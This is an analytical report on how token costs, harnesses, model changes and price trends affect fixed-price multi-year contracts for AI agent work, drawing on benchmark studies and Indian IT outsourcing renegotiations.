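A new version of a model can also use more tokens than the last one. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more per task, at $3.76 instead of $3.14. The cost rose despite a cut in the price of cached input, which would have led a provider looking only at the price list to expect a saving. Without that cut, the cost per task would have been about $5.16.

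Eight days after the $3.76 figure was published, Artificial Analysis published a cost of $7.63 per task for the same model at the same effort setting. The model's score also fell from 66 to 53, so the firm had evidently revised the tests in between. A published cost per task applies only to that version of the benchmark, and even the ratio between two models' costs may change in the next version.

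Effort settings give the provider some control over token use. Astra's cost per task ranged from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at the maximum. Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, and its score on the earlier version of the benchmark rose from 58 to 66. Going from the second-highest setting to the highest was poor value, adding one point for an extra $1.04 per task. For a provider with a fixed price, the choice of effort can matter as much as the choice of model, and a contract that specifies only the model leaves the effort setting open.

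### Differences between harnesses

The harness determines what goes into each prompt, so it also affects the bill. Ali and colleagues measured this effect by running 22 business tasks on six models, first with Writer's old harness and then with its new one. The tasks included finding information in documents, writing text, making presentations and using outside software. The new harness cut the average cost per task by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12, and the number of tokens by 38%, from 14,200 to 8,800. Costs fell for every model, by 33% to 61%. The quality score went from 0.78 to 0.81, which Ali and colleagues treat as no change because there were so few tasks.

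Another company would probably not get the same savings. Writer was testing its own product against its own earlier software, which sent a system prompt of about 49 kilobytes in every round. The paper also charges all input at the full price, ignoring the cache discount that would have reduced the cost of the earlier software's repeated input.

The absolute figures don't fit together well either. At about four characters per token, 49 kilobytes is roughly 12,000 tokens, so two rounds would exceed the reported average of 14,200 for a whole task. And $0.21 for 14,200 tokens is almost $15 per million, which is Claude Sonnet 4.6's price for output tokens alone, even though most of the tokens should be input and some of the six models are low-cost. The direction of the result is plausible, but the dollar amounts are not a sound basis for setting a price.

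Liu and Han ran a more careful test and got less uniform results. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. Switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest problems, and so did running the same harness again.

The harness's effect on cost depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode without solving detectably more problems. Liu and Han attribute such differences to the fixed text that the harness sends in every round, how much history it keeps, and how many rounds the model takes.

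The fixed text is 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Adding 15,800 tokens, the difference between the largest and the smallest, would raise the cost of the twenty-round example from 25 to 31 cents. But less fixed text doesn't guarantee a lower bill. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three, taking 141 rounds to Claude Code's 104.

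Other studies report everything from small differences to enormous ones:

| Study | What it compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| *Harness or Model?* (2026) | A neutral harness with the model developers' own | 1.2 to 1.6 times the cost per solved task |
| *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) | Claude Code with a minimal harness | 5 to 30 times the cost per success |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) | Three open-source harnesses | 40 times the tokens per solved task |

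The last figure is the least useful for pricing because it counts tokens. The paper equates 40 times the tokens with 40 times the spending, all else being equal, but in extra rounds the agent mostly rereads cached text, so cost rises more slowly than token count. In the worked example, going from 20 rounds to 100 multiplies the tokens by about 19 and the cost by 8. The studies do agree that the harness affects cost much more than it affects the share of tasks the agent completes. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from 100 coding tasks.

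This makes it harder for an agent provider to estimate the savings from switching to a cheaper model, because the harness that was cheapest with the old model may not be cheapest with the new one. Updates to the harness can also raise costs. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness nearly doubled token use on a fixed model, with no significant gain in its score. A provider would go through many releases over a three-year contract.

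### Why removing tokens can raise the cost

Deleting old text avoids the high cost of rereading it, but a cache works only up to the first change in the prompt. *Context Has a Price* (2026) explains that the customer pays the full price again for everything after that point.

In the worked example, the prompt in round 21 is 50,000 tokens long, of which 48,000 are in the cache, and reading it costs 0.9 cents. If the harness deletes the 10,000 oldest tokens of history, the starting context is still in the cache, but the model has to read the remaining 30,000 tokens at the full price, so the round's input costs 6.1 cents. The deletion saves a tenth of a cent in each later round, so the provider loses money on it unless the agent continues for more than fifty further rounds.

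A better method is to remove text before it enters the history. Several tools do this by shortening what an agent's commands and searches return. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, PointFive, 2026) tested three of them with Claude Code. Its main experiment included 2,908 runs on 103 coding tasks with three Claude models, and measured cost by what Anthropic billed. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of the tokens in the agent's tool output, but the cost rose by 6.8%.

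The 38.4% is a share of tool output, not of all tokens. Tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so removing that much of it could save at most 1.3%. Nearly three-quarters of the cost came from Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions, which the compression tools couldn't compress. When the agent needed something that a compression tool had removed, it also searched again, reread files or ran more tests, and each extra round resent the whole prompt.

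The exact size of the increase is uncertain. It was 11.5% when the compressed run came before the ordinary one and 4.0% when it came after, although the two figures are within the range of chance. The runs were also short, averaging about four and a half rounds, so the fixed instructions made up a larger part of the bill than they would in a long job. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact increase or the length of the runs. Across tasks, the amount of tool output removed had almost no relationship to the change in the bill (a correlation of 0.15).

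*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* found the same problem with deleting text from the history afterwards. In every configuration whose cost rose, part of the increase came from paying full price again for text that had been cached. Runs also became longer when the harness deleted tool output.

A better harness may still save money. Writer's new harness keeps the beginning of the prompt identical from round to round so that it stays in the cache, writes very long tool results to a file the agent can consult, and summarises old history only when the prompt reaches 80% of the permitted length. Writer therefore rarely pays to rebuild the cache. A provider that wants to know whether a change saves money should compare the total bill per completed task before and after, because removing tokens can raise the bill.

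### How far the coding results carry over

Most of these measurements come from software development, where benchmarks have tests that show whether the agent succeeded. Businesses also buy agents to answer customers, process documents and do research. Input builds up the same way in any task where the harness resends the history each round, but the number of rounds and the amount of text per round can be very different.

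Some office work takes about as many rounds as coding. On Artificial Analysis's set of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra averaged 24 rounds and Fable 5.1 averaged 60. Under the worked example's assumptions, 24 rounds would cost about 31 cents and 60 rounds about 96 cents. Taking fewer rounds may have hurt Astra's results, since it scored lower on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45.

A simple customer query may need only a few rounds. In the worked example, four rounds cost 5.6 cents, and the starting context accounts for 41% of that, compared with 10% in the forty-round run. A provider can save most on short jobs by trimming the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, while limiting the number of rounds matters more on long ones.

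Waiting can add a cost that coding benchmarks don't capture. A customer may take an hour to reply, or a manager a day to approve a payment, and the cache may expire in the meantime. If it expired before round 21 of the example, reading the 48,000 previously cached tokens at full price would cost an extra 9 cents, more than a third of the total cost of the first twenty rounds.

There is less evidence on how models and harnesses compare outside coding. Liu and Han also tested one model on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis tasks, and again found no harness that was consistently more successful, but they don't report costs for those tasks. Writer's 22 tasks are closer to ordinary business use, but have the problems already described.

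Token use can vary much more in daily work than on a benchmark, as the JetBrains records show. Agarwal and colleagues grouped engineers' weeks by the number of commits, which are saved changes to the code. Within each group, token use at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times that at the 10th. Commits capture only part of what the engineers did. In a separate survey at the company, technical staff had used their agent for analysis, research, planning or other non-coding work in nearly nine out of ten cases. A provider that sells a general-purpose agent at one price per user would have to cover that whole range.

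## Forecasting the cost of a three-year fixed price

A provider that quotes a fixed price per task needs to predict the average cost per task over the whole contract, not the cost of each task. Agents are bad at predicting the cost of a single task, but over a large contract those errors mostly cancel out. The effects of a change in token prices, a new model or a shift to harder tasks don't cancel out, because each affects every task at once, and these changes are very hard to predict three years ahead.

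### Predicting the cost of one task

Before their eight models started work, Bai and colleagues asked them to estimate how many tokens they would need. Each agent could look through the code and run the existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. It had to break the estimate down by stage, following a worked example written by a person. The researchers collected three estimates per model for each of the 500 problems and compared them with the number of tokens the agents used.

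The estimates were only loosely related to actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its own output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. For input tokens, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi K2. All the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens, where the estimates stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. Without the worked example, the two models that could still follow the instructions did worse, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.21.

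A provider can correct for estimates that are always too low by scaling them up, but scaling does not improve a weak correlation. The estimates also add to the cost. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32%, while those from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. Bai and colleagues suggest using such estimates to flag expensive tasks for approval before they run, and conclude that charging by consumption will probably remain the most practical approach until predictions improve. Charging by consumption makes sense when a provider quotes one task at a time, but a provider that sells thousands of tasks at the same price can tolerate poor individual estimates if the average is right.

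How the buyer describes the work also affects its cost. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five problems from the same benchmark. Each problem came in twelve versions: a full description, nine shorter ones, the raw output of a failing test, and one that gave away the solution. The model attempted every version 15 times at each of three effort settings. Smékal excluded the version that gave away the solution from the analysis because a real request is unlikely to contain the solution.

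Cutting the full description down to a plain statement of what the user needs raised the average cost by 29.7%. The shorter description saved about 550 tokens, but the agent needed 16% more rounds to succeed. Cost rose by between 13% and 24% on four of the problems and by 115% on the fifth. With only five problems, the average is uncertain (the 90% interval runs from 5.1% to 58.7%, and a 95% interval just includes zero), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Removing a single minor section, such as the list of assumptions, made no measurable difference.

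The description had no measurable effect on how much repeated runs varied. With the same description and effort setting, a run's cost was typically within a factor of about 1.34 of the usual amount, or a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean. Better instructions may therefore lower a provider's average cost, but they won't make individual runs proportionally more predictable. The effort setting mattered more. Typical cost rose from 12 cents a run at low effort to 56 cents at maximum.

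Smékal then tried to predict the cost of a new problem. The method used four problems to estimate how cost changes with the description and the effort setting, then one 11-cent run on the fifth to set the overall level. The typical error was 36%, falling to 25% with ten trial runs. After a single trial run, a provider would have had to budget 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in nine cases out of ten.

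The paper compares the 36% error with an error of 161% when there is no trial run, but that comparison overstates the benefit of a trial run. As the formula is written, the prediction without a trial run is centred on $1, whatever the other four problems cost. A guess based on the typical cost of those four would have been about 75% off, judging by the median costs in the paper. A trial run still halves that error, so a provider preparing a quote can learn a lot by running a sample of the buyer's own tasks.

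More data and a more elaborate method don't help much before the work starts. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecasting program on recorded agent runs, using a collection of 11,712 runs on 240 tasks with six models. Before a run began, the program's error was on average 2.2% larger than that of the best rival method in each comparison. Once the agent had completed some calls, the program's error in predicting the remaining tokens was 27.8% smaller than the best rival's. The program also gave a range meant to contain the true total 90% of the time. At the start of a task, that range was about 750,000 tokens wide on average and contained the true total 82% of the time.

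Forecasts made during a run can help a provider control costs. Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs and used the forecasts to decide which to stop. This used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and just as many runs finished. However, they didn't check how many of the finished runs had solved the task, and their result doesn't help a provider decide what price to offer before the contract begins.

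### Which errors average out

The standard deviation measures how far individual tasks typically lie from the average. If a provider handles N independent tasks, the uncertainty in their average cost (the standard error) is:

**standard error = standard deviation ÷ √N**

Suppose the standard deviation of the cost per task equals the mean, so that a task with an average cost of 25 cents often costs almost nothing or 50 cents. The standard error of the average is then 10% for 100 tasks and 1% for 10,000. For a million tasks it is 0.1%, or $250 on a token bill of $250,000.

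This is a reasonable assumption for a mixture of tasks. The median costs of Smékal's five problems ranged from 11 cents to $1.16, with a standard deviation of about 80% of their mean. Other work could vary more, but even if the standard deviation were three times the mean, the standard error of the average cost over 10,000 tasks would be only 3% of the mean.

The formula only works if the tasks are independent, and tasks from the same user often aren't. In the JetBrains records, Agarwal and colleagues found that differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly token use, and that the heaviest third of users consumed 79% of all tokens. If 100 people send 10,000 tasks in total, the uncertainty may be closer to that for 100 independent tasks than for 10,000. Averaging therefore protects a provider with a few large customers less than you would expect from its task count.

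Users' habits are fairly stable, however, which helps with forecasting. Rankings of the JetBrains engineers differed considerably between two single weeks (a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6), but the researchers estimate a reliability of 0.87 for rankings based on five-week totals. A pilot of several weeks would therefore be much more useful than a demonstration for predicting which of a buyer's staff will use the most tokens, but it would not show how much they will use after the next model comes out.

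### Changes that affect every task

If every task becomes 20% more expensive, the average also rises by 20%, however many tasks there are. With an uncertainty of c in these common changes and s in individual tasks, both as a share of the mean, the uncertainty in the average is:

**total uncertainty = √(c² + s² ÷ N)**

With c at 20% and s at 100%, the total uncertainty is 22% for 100 tasks and 20% for 10,000. Another million tasks would make practically no difference. Selling more tasks can remove most of the uncertainty that comes from individual tasks, but it leaves the provider just as exposed to a price increase.

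A new model is one such common change. A frontier model released during the five-week JetBrains study accounted for 45% of all token spending within two weeks. Agarwal and colleagues found that engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used the new model. Some of the increase may have come from harder tasks, since the engineers chose when to use the model, but the researchers still advise companies to revise their budgets after a release. For a task that uses 25 cents of tokens, a 45% increase at the same token price would add about 11 cents.

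A new tokenizer has a similar effect. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work and AI spending, found that the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 made the same workload cost 40% more than on Opus 4.6, at the same list prices. In actual use, weekly costs rose less, with increases ranging from about 15% for heavy users to 21% for light ones, because the tokens the model used for reasoning diluted the effect.

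Over three years, a provider can't avoid changing models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells tokens from many companies. They found that model developers announced a model's retirement after a median of eleven months and stopped serving it after sixteen. A provider that started the contract on a new model and always replaced it with another new one would typically be on its third by the end. Each change brings a different price and a different number of tokens per task.

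Forecasts from the old model may not carry over to the new one. When Ouyang and colleagues applied their program to an unfamiliar model, its predictions for single calls were slightly less accurate than that model's historical median. Adding results from 20 tasks on the new model reduced the program's error to 5% below the median's.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the quality-adjusted price of tokens fell by about 70% a year between 2024 and 2026, nearly all of it through new models rather than price cuts on existing ones. A provider that forecasts its costs using the new model's price and the old model's token count combines two numbers that will probably never apply at the same time.

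The buyer can also increase the tokens needed per task. If it improves its help pages, customers with easy questions may stop asking the agent, leaving it with the harder ones. If its staff start writing shorter requests, Smékal's results suggest that the agent will need more tokens for each one. Neither change affects the number of tasks enough for the provider to notice, so it may not find out until its token bill arrives.

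### A contract at 50 cents a task

The following scenarios are hypothetical. A provider agrees to handle one million tasks a year for three years at $0.50 each. In the first year, each task costs $0.25 in tokens and $0.10 for everything else, so the provider earns $0.15 per task, a margin of 30%. If costs stayed the same, it would earn $450,000 over the three years.

| Scenario | Token cost per task, years 1 to 3 | Margin per task, years 1 to 3 | Three-year margin |
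|---|---|---|---|
| A. Token prices halve each year, token use stays the same | $0.25, $0.125, $0.0625 | $0.15, $0.275, $0.3375 | $762,500 |
| B. Token prices halve each year, tokens per task triple | $0.25, $0.375, $0.5625 | $0.15, $0.025, −$0.1625 | $12,500 |
| C. Token prices double once after year 1, tokens per task rise 50% each year | $0.25, $0.75, $1.125 | $0.15, −$0.35, −$0.725 | −$925,000 |

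In scenario A the contract looks very profitable for the provider. But by the third year a task costs only $0.1625 to deliver, so a rival could charge about $0.23 and still have a 30% margin. The buyer would be paying more than twice that.

Scenario B has the same price cuts, but the token cost of a task still rises by half each year, because each token costs half as much as the year before and the agent uses three times as many. The contract earns a total profit of $175,000 in the first two years and loses most of it in the third, so a provider that checked its results after the second year might think the price was safe.

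Most of the damage in scenario C comes from the price increase. Without it, token costs would follow the same path as in scenario B, leaving a three-year profit of about $12,500 even with 50% growth in token use. Google doubled the price of two of its models in one day, so the increase is possible. However, a provider would normally look for a cheaper model before paying the higher price for two years. Whether it found one would depend on how well the alternatives did the work.

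The results of scenarios A and C differ by $1,687,500. Random variation across a million tasks changes the yearly total by only a few hundred dollars if the tasks are independent, so improving predictions for individual tasks addresses the smaller source of uncertainty.

### The break-even rule

Let d be the yearly fall in the price of a token and g the yearly growth in tokens per task. Next year's token cost is this year's multiplied by (1 − d) × (1 + g). It stays the same when that product equals 1, which gives:

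**g = d ÷ (1 − d)**

If prices fall by 20%, for example, token use can rise by 25% before a task costs more. When prices rise, d is negative. If the price doubles (d = −100%), the agent would have to use half as many tokens to keep the cost the same.

The rule shows when token costs start to rise, but the contract can still make money after that point. In the example, the provider has $0.40 a task left for tokens after paying its other costs, and it needs only $0.25 in the first year. The token cost of a task could rise steadily by about 51% a year before the whole three-year margin disappeared. The table gives both limits for several rates of price decline.

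| Yearly fall in token price | Growth in tokens per task that keeps the token cost level | Growth that wipes out the three-year margin |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 51% |
| 18% (flagship trend in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | 22% | 84% |
| 36% (mid-tier trend in the same paper) | 56% | 136% |
| 50% (scenarios A and B) | 100% | 202% |
| 70% (Zhang and colleagues) | 233% | 404% |

The rows differ so much that a provider can't choose a safe rate of growth in token use until it decides which price trend applies to it. The 70% figure is for a provider that keeps the same quality standard and moves to new models as they come out. A provider that has promised its buyer the best available model should look at the top of the table, since flagship prices fall more slowly and sometimes rise.

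The fivefold rise in costs that Gartner forecasts would make the example contract unprofitable. Even spread over three years, it is about 71% a year, well above the 51% limit.

### How fast token use is growing

There seems to be no published record of how many tokens agents have used on the same business task over several years. The best evidence on the combined effect of prices and token use comes from benchmarks. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the token prices at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. The result combines d and g in a single figure.

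The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI found that the price of a token fell faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The two rates differ partly because newer models write more reasoning tokens. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and did more reasoning.

In the example contract, the provider would make a profit of $890,000 over three years if token costs fell fivefold each year, and lose $2.05 million if they tripled each year. Which way costs move depends largely on what the provider has promised. They should fall if the agent only has to keep doing the same work equally well, but may rise quickly if the buyer expects it to match the best agent on the market each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* similarly argues that high costs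 per task may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls so fast.

These benchmark rates are probably too extreme for most contracts. The fall of 5 to 10 times applies to models that offered the best combination of price and score, and the fall across all models was about half as fast. At the lowest ability level that Gundlach and colleagues tracked on a set of science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. The costs of a provider that handles simple customer queries may fall at a rate closer to that than to the average. Two of the three benchmarks also consist of questions that a model answers without tools, and the third, on software problems, had only 21 price records.

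Evidence from real use suggests that token use is growing, but most of it doesn't measure tokens per task. *State of AI* (2026) examined records of billions of requests on OpenRouter over about two years. *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*, a commentary on that study, reports that the average number of input tokens per request roughly quadrupled. If that took the full two years, the number doubled each year, which would cancel a yearly halving of prices if all tokens cost the same. But a request is only one call to a model. If an agent also makes more calls per task, its token use per task would grow even faster. The average request would also grow if customers started sending more long coding jobs, even if existing work used no more tokens than before.

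Company records show faster growth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Output, measured in merged pull requests (approved sets of code changes), nearly doubled after ten months. The later JetBrains paper by Agarwal and colleagues reports that output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level while token spending rose at least twentyfold, so spending per pull request rose more than ninefold.

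That figure is an upper limit at best for growth in tokens per task. AI wrote almost none of the pull requests at the beginning and about 90% by the end, so much of the increase came from developers handing over work they had previously done themselves. A provider whose agent does all the work from the start of the contract wouldn't see that part of the growth. The company also set no limit on tokens.

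Jellyfish found that the typical user at a median company cost $5 a month in August 2025 and $81 in May 2026. It also found that token use per person rose 648% around the launch of the first feature that let several agents work together, and 25% to 50% around each later launch of new agent features. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed.

Use per person also combines two kinds of growth that affect a provider differently. A provider charging by the task earns more revenue when people give the agent more tasks, but not when each task takes more tokens. Under a fixed price per user, both kinds of growth would reduce the provider's margin.

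This evidence does not support a single growth rate. A rise of 50% a year, as in scenario C, looks quite possible, since a single model change at JetBrains came with 45% more tokens and some agent software has nearly doubled its token use over a series of updates. A tripling every year, as in scenario B, would be unusual for work that stays the same, though less so for an agent whose tasks keep getting bigger. A provider has some control over g, because it can hold down effort settings and choose models by their cost per task, but it has much less influence over d.

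### Why a higher price doesn't solve the problem

The obvious response to uncertain costs is to charge more. To break even in scenario C, the provider would have to charge about $0.81 a task from the start, 62% more than in the example. It would then have to win the contract against companies with a different view of the future. Three providers that have the same costs today and want the same 30% margin over the full term would bid very different prices:

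| Scenario the provider expects | Average cost per task over three years | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.246 | $0.35 |
| B | $0.496 | $0.71 |
| C | $0.808 | $1.15 |

The provider that expects scenario A would win, even though it would make almost nothing in the first year. If costs then followed scenario B, it would lose about $437,500. Economists call this the winner's curse. When bidders are unsure what something will cost, the lowest bid often comes from the one that has underestimated the cost most. A provider that wins against more cautious bidders therefore has reason to suspect that its forecast is too low.

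A buyer that accepts a high fixed price risks overpaying. In the third year of scenario A, it would pay $500,000 for work that a rival provider would do for about $232,000. The buyer could threaten to leave when the contract ends, hold back new projects or, if it has promised no minimum volume, send its tasks elsewhere. The provider may cut its price to keep the customer. In that case, the fixed price protects the provider much less than the contract suggests, because the buyer has good reason to renegotiate in the years when the provider would have made the most.

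Renegotiation can greatly reduce the provider's expected profit. If the three scenarios were equally likely, the contract at $0.50 would lose $50,000 on average. If the buyer in scenario A gets the price reduced each year to the level that leaves a 30% margin, the profit in that scenario drops from $762,500 to about $316,000, and the average loss grows to about $199,000. The equal weights are arbitrary, but any chance of such a renegotiation lowers the expected profit if the provider gets no matching relief when costs rise.

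The number of tasks can work against the provider in the same way, because the provider tends to get more work when it loses money on each task and less when it makes a profit. In the third year of scenario C, a task costs the provider $1.225, and a rival that wanted a 30% margin would charge $1.75. A buyer with a contract at $0.50 would want to send as much work as possible, and the provider would lose another $145,000 on every extra 200,000 tasks. In scenario A, the same buyer would want to send as little as possible.

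Scenario C is also risky for the buyer. A provider that loses 72.5 cents on every task has a strong reason to use a cheaper model, lower the effort setting or stop difficult runs early. The buyer might not easily spot those changes unless the contract specifies how to measure quality. The provider could also ask for a higher price, or it could go out of business and leave the buyer to find a replacement at $1.75 a task, three and a half times its budget.

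## What has happened to multi-year outsourcing contracts

IT and business-process outsourcing is the closest we have to a test of multi-year prices for agent work. Companies have long paid outside firms to maintain their software, staff their help desks and process their accounts, often under contracts of three to five years. Those firms are now moving more of the work to agents. In 2026 many clients asked for lower prices, some mid-contract, because agents reduce the number of people the work needs. Token costs have barely shown up in the outsourcing firms' published results, and clients seem to pay for at least some of the tokens themselves.

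Most of the evidence comes from India, whose IT industry earns about $315 billion a year. Nearly all the evidence is from providers and the analysts who follow them, because clients rarely discuss their contracts publicly.

### How these contracts set a price

Older outsourcing contracts mostly charge for labour in some form. Under a time-and-material contract, the client pays for the hours worked or for a number of full-time staff. Help desks often charge for each request for help, called a ticket. In a fixed-price contract, the agreed fee may fall each year because the client expects the provider to become more efficient. In TCS's *Transcript of the Q1 2026-27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), an analyst puts the usual gain at 3% to 5% a year. Five yearly reductions of that size would lower the fee by 14% to 23%.

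Agents can save more labour than that, and the type of contract determines who benefits first. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives the example of three engineers doing work that used to take five. Under a time-and-material contract, the client's bill falls by 40% as soon as the provider removes two engineers. If the price is fixed, the provider keeps the saving until the next negotiation.

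Tech Mahindra, one of the larger Indian providers, has gained in this way. In its *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), an analyst said that the company's IT headcount had fallen by 7% in a year. Chief executive Mohit Joshi replied that IT revenue had continued to grow, and attributed the fall in headcount to greater efficiency in the company's "very large fixed price portfolio". Prices in contracts like these were based on human labour, so the provider began with a large cost that AI could reduce. A provider that bases its price on agents from the start does not have that room for savings.

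### Lower prices, and perhaps shorter contracts

*AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026), a Reuters report from August, describes a market in which clients have more bargaining power than providers. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized provider, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25% to 30% less. Some providers have also tied fees to results, as TCS has in most of its finance and HR contracts, or agreed to share savings with the client.

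The figures that companies and analysts give for AI's effect are far apart, partly because they measure different things:

| Source of the figure | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst on TCS's call | 3–5% a year | The usual productivity gain in outsourcing |
| TCS's chief executive | 10–15% | The gain from AI over the length of a project |
| Persistent's chief executive | 25–30% | The price cut that clients ask for |
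| Tech Mahindra's chief executive | 70–80% | The gain that some rivals build into five-year deals |

TCS's figure is surprisingly low. If it covers the whole gain over a five-year contract, it is no better than the old norm. When the analyst asked whether the gain came every year, chief executive K Krithivasan said it depended on the type of project. He also said TCS can offer clients a "front loaded" commitment and even it out over the term. The client then gets much of the price cut early, while TCS makes much of the saving later and bears the risk that the saving arrives late or is smaller than expected.

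Clients also get something different from what they ask for. Zerodha's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* quotes Jayesh Sanghrajka, the finance chief of Infosys, as saying productivity gains will largely go back to the client. Yet in Infosys' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Sanghrajka said the company's prices were still rising overall, though by less than it had planned. Newer AI work sells at higher prices, which can hide price cuts on older work. Krithivasan similarly said clients often respond to a saving by giving TCS more work, so its revenue hardly changes.

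There is less evidence that contracts are getting shorter. Executives told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that uncertainty about AI was shortening them, but the article gives no figures. According to Sanghrajka, large deals at Infosys still run for three to five years on average, and the largest can run longer. At TCS, many AI projects last only one or two quarters, after which the company has to win new ones. If providers sell more of these short projects, the average contract could get shorter even if contracts to run clients' systems last as long as before.

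Infosys also walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense, according to the Reuters article. Sanghrajka said the decision, which involved a European manufacturer, had "nothing to do with the client behaviour in terms of AI". The decision and lower spending by that client will together reduce Infosys's revenue by slightly over 1% this financial year. AI may still have contributed indirectly, since Sanghrajka blamed the company's weaker prices on both tougher competition and clients' demands for productivity.

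### Contracts reopened before renewal

Clients normally waited until shortly before a contract ended to ask for a lower price. HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026) reports that they increasingly reopen contracts within two years of signing. The pressure to renegotiate is greatest on contracts worth more than $50 million a year. Phil Fersht, who runs HFS, says providers priced most of the large contracts from 2024 and early 2025 before agents changed what the work costs.

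Industry executives point to an older group of long contracts that clients signed during the pandemic and now consider overpriced. A contract from 2021 would be about five years old, so the two-year figure fits only the newer group. Both groups are likely targets for renegotiation because they have time left to run, and even a small percentage cut on a large contract saves enough to justify negotiating.

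Dhruvaraj found the trend strongest in software development, testing and maintenance. Contracts that charge by the hour, by headcount or by the ticket face the most pressure. AI agents on help desks can now reset passwords, route requests and fix simple problems with little or no human involvement, so a per-ticket price based on human labor soon looks too high. Some clients ask for more work at the same price, a share of the savings, or a promise of faster delivery instead of a lower price.

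It isn't clear how common these renegotiations are. Biswajit Maity, an analyst at Gartner, told Dhruvaraj that they were becoming more common but were "not yet widespread". Most involve large companies with experienced purchasing teams that can measure what AI has saved, while other clients are still working that out. Joshi said one or two clients had hesitated over multi-year deals because they were unsure about things such as whether to do the work themselves and what to do about AI, but that this was little different from earlier years. HFS Research could not identify specific contracts. When an analyst asked Infosys how much of its existing business it had repriced, chief executive Salil Parekh declined to say.

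The sources of these accounts also have their own interests. Providers want to reassure investors, and HFS Research advises companies on outsourcing, so it benefits when clients think their contracts need reviewing.

Parekh said that clients make these requests when the AI developers make progress or when the clients believe a saving has become possible. He said they always ask at renewal, and sometimes earlier. Since developers release new models every few months, a provider with a five-year contract could face such requests many times, and it may have to give up part of a saving before it has made one. All of these accounts describe clients asking to pay less, and none describes a provider reopening a contract because its token bill had gone up.

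### Price guarantees of five to seven years

Some providers have instead promised more over longer terms. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues report Joshi's complaint that rivals' five- to seven-year deals assumed productivity gains of 70% to 80%, and that rivals were also committing to fixed prices while chips became more expensive. On the call itself, Joshi gave these as two separate examples of what he called irrational competition.

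Joshi said that labour productivity gains of 70% or 80% over a five-year deal were "not visible today" unless the client also made big changes to its processes or systems. A provider that promises such gains therefore depends on changes that the client may never make.

Suppose a provider charges $10 million and spends $8 million in the first year, and its fee falls in equal steps to $3 million in the fifth. Its costs also fall in equal steps, but by only 40%, the saving from using three engineers instead of five. The provider then makes $3.15 million in the first three years and loses $2.65 million in the last two. Joshi didn't say how rivals spread the gains over the years, and a deal that cut the price later would be less risky for the provider.

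The other example was infrastructure, meaning the computers and storage that a provider supplies or runs for a client. Memory and chip prices were rising by about 20% a year, according to Joshi, and Tech Mahindra refused to fix them for clients for three or five years. At that rate, equipment that costs $100 in the first year costs $144 in the third and $207 in the fifth. A provider that bought the same amount each year for five years would pay, on average, 49% more per year than in the first year.

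Neither example concerns token prices, but promising to hold a token price for five years would be a similar bet. Joshi named no competitors and was explaining to investors why Tech Mahindra was cautious, so his remarks are one company's account of its rivals. Tech Mahindra makes ambitious promises too. One of its recent healthcare contracts ties payment to targets that include about 40% fewer help-desk tickets.

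### Who pays for the tokens

When a provider's engineers use agents on a client's software, the client can give them access through its own account with a model developer, or the provider can buy the tokens and recover the cost through its price. Who buys the tokens matters more than how the contract is labeled, because a fixed fee that excludes tokens exposes the provider to far less risk than one that includes them.

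The large Indian providers mostly describe token costs as something their clients have to manage. Parekh said that Infosys's software chooses between 15 models for each task so that clients can "optimize their token cost". That wording suggests that clients pay for the tokens this software uses, but leaves unclear who pays for those used by the more than 80,000 Infosys employees who work with coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, mostly on client projects.

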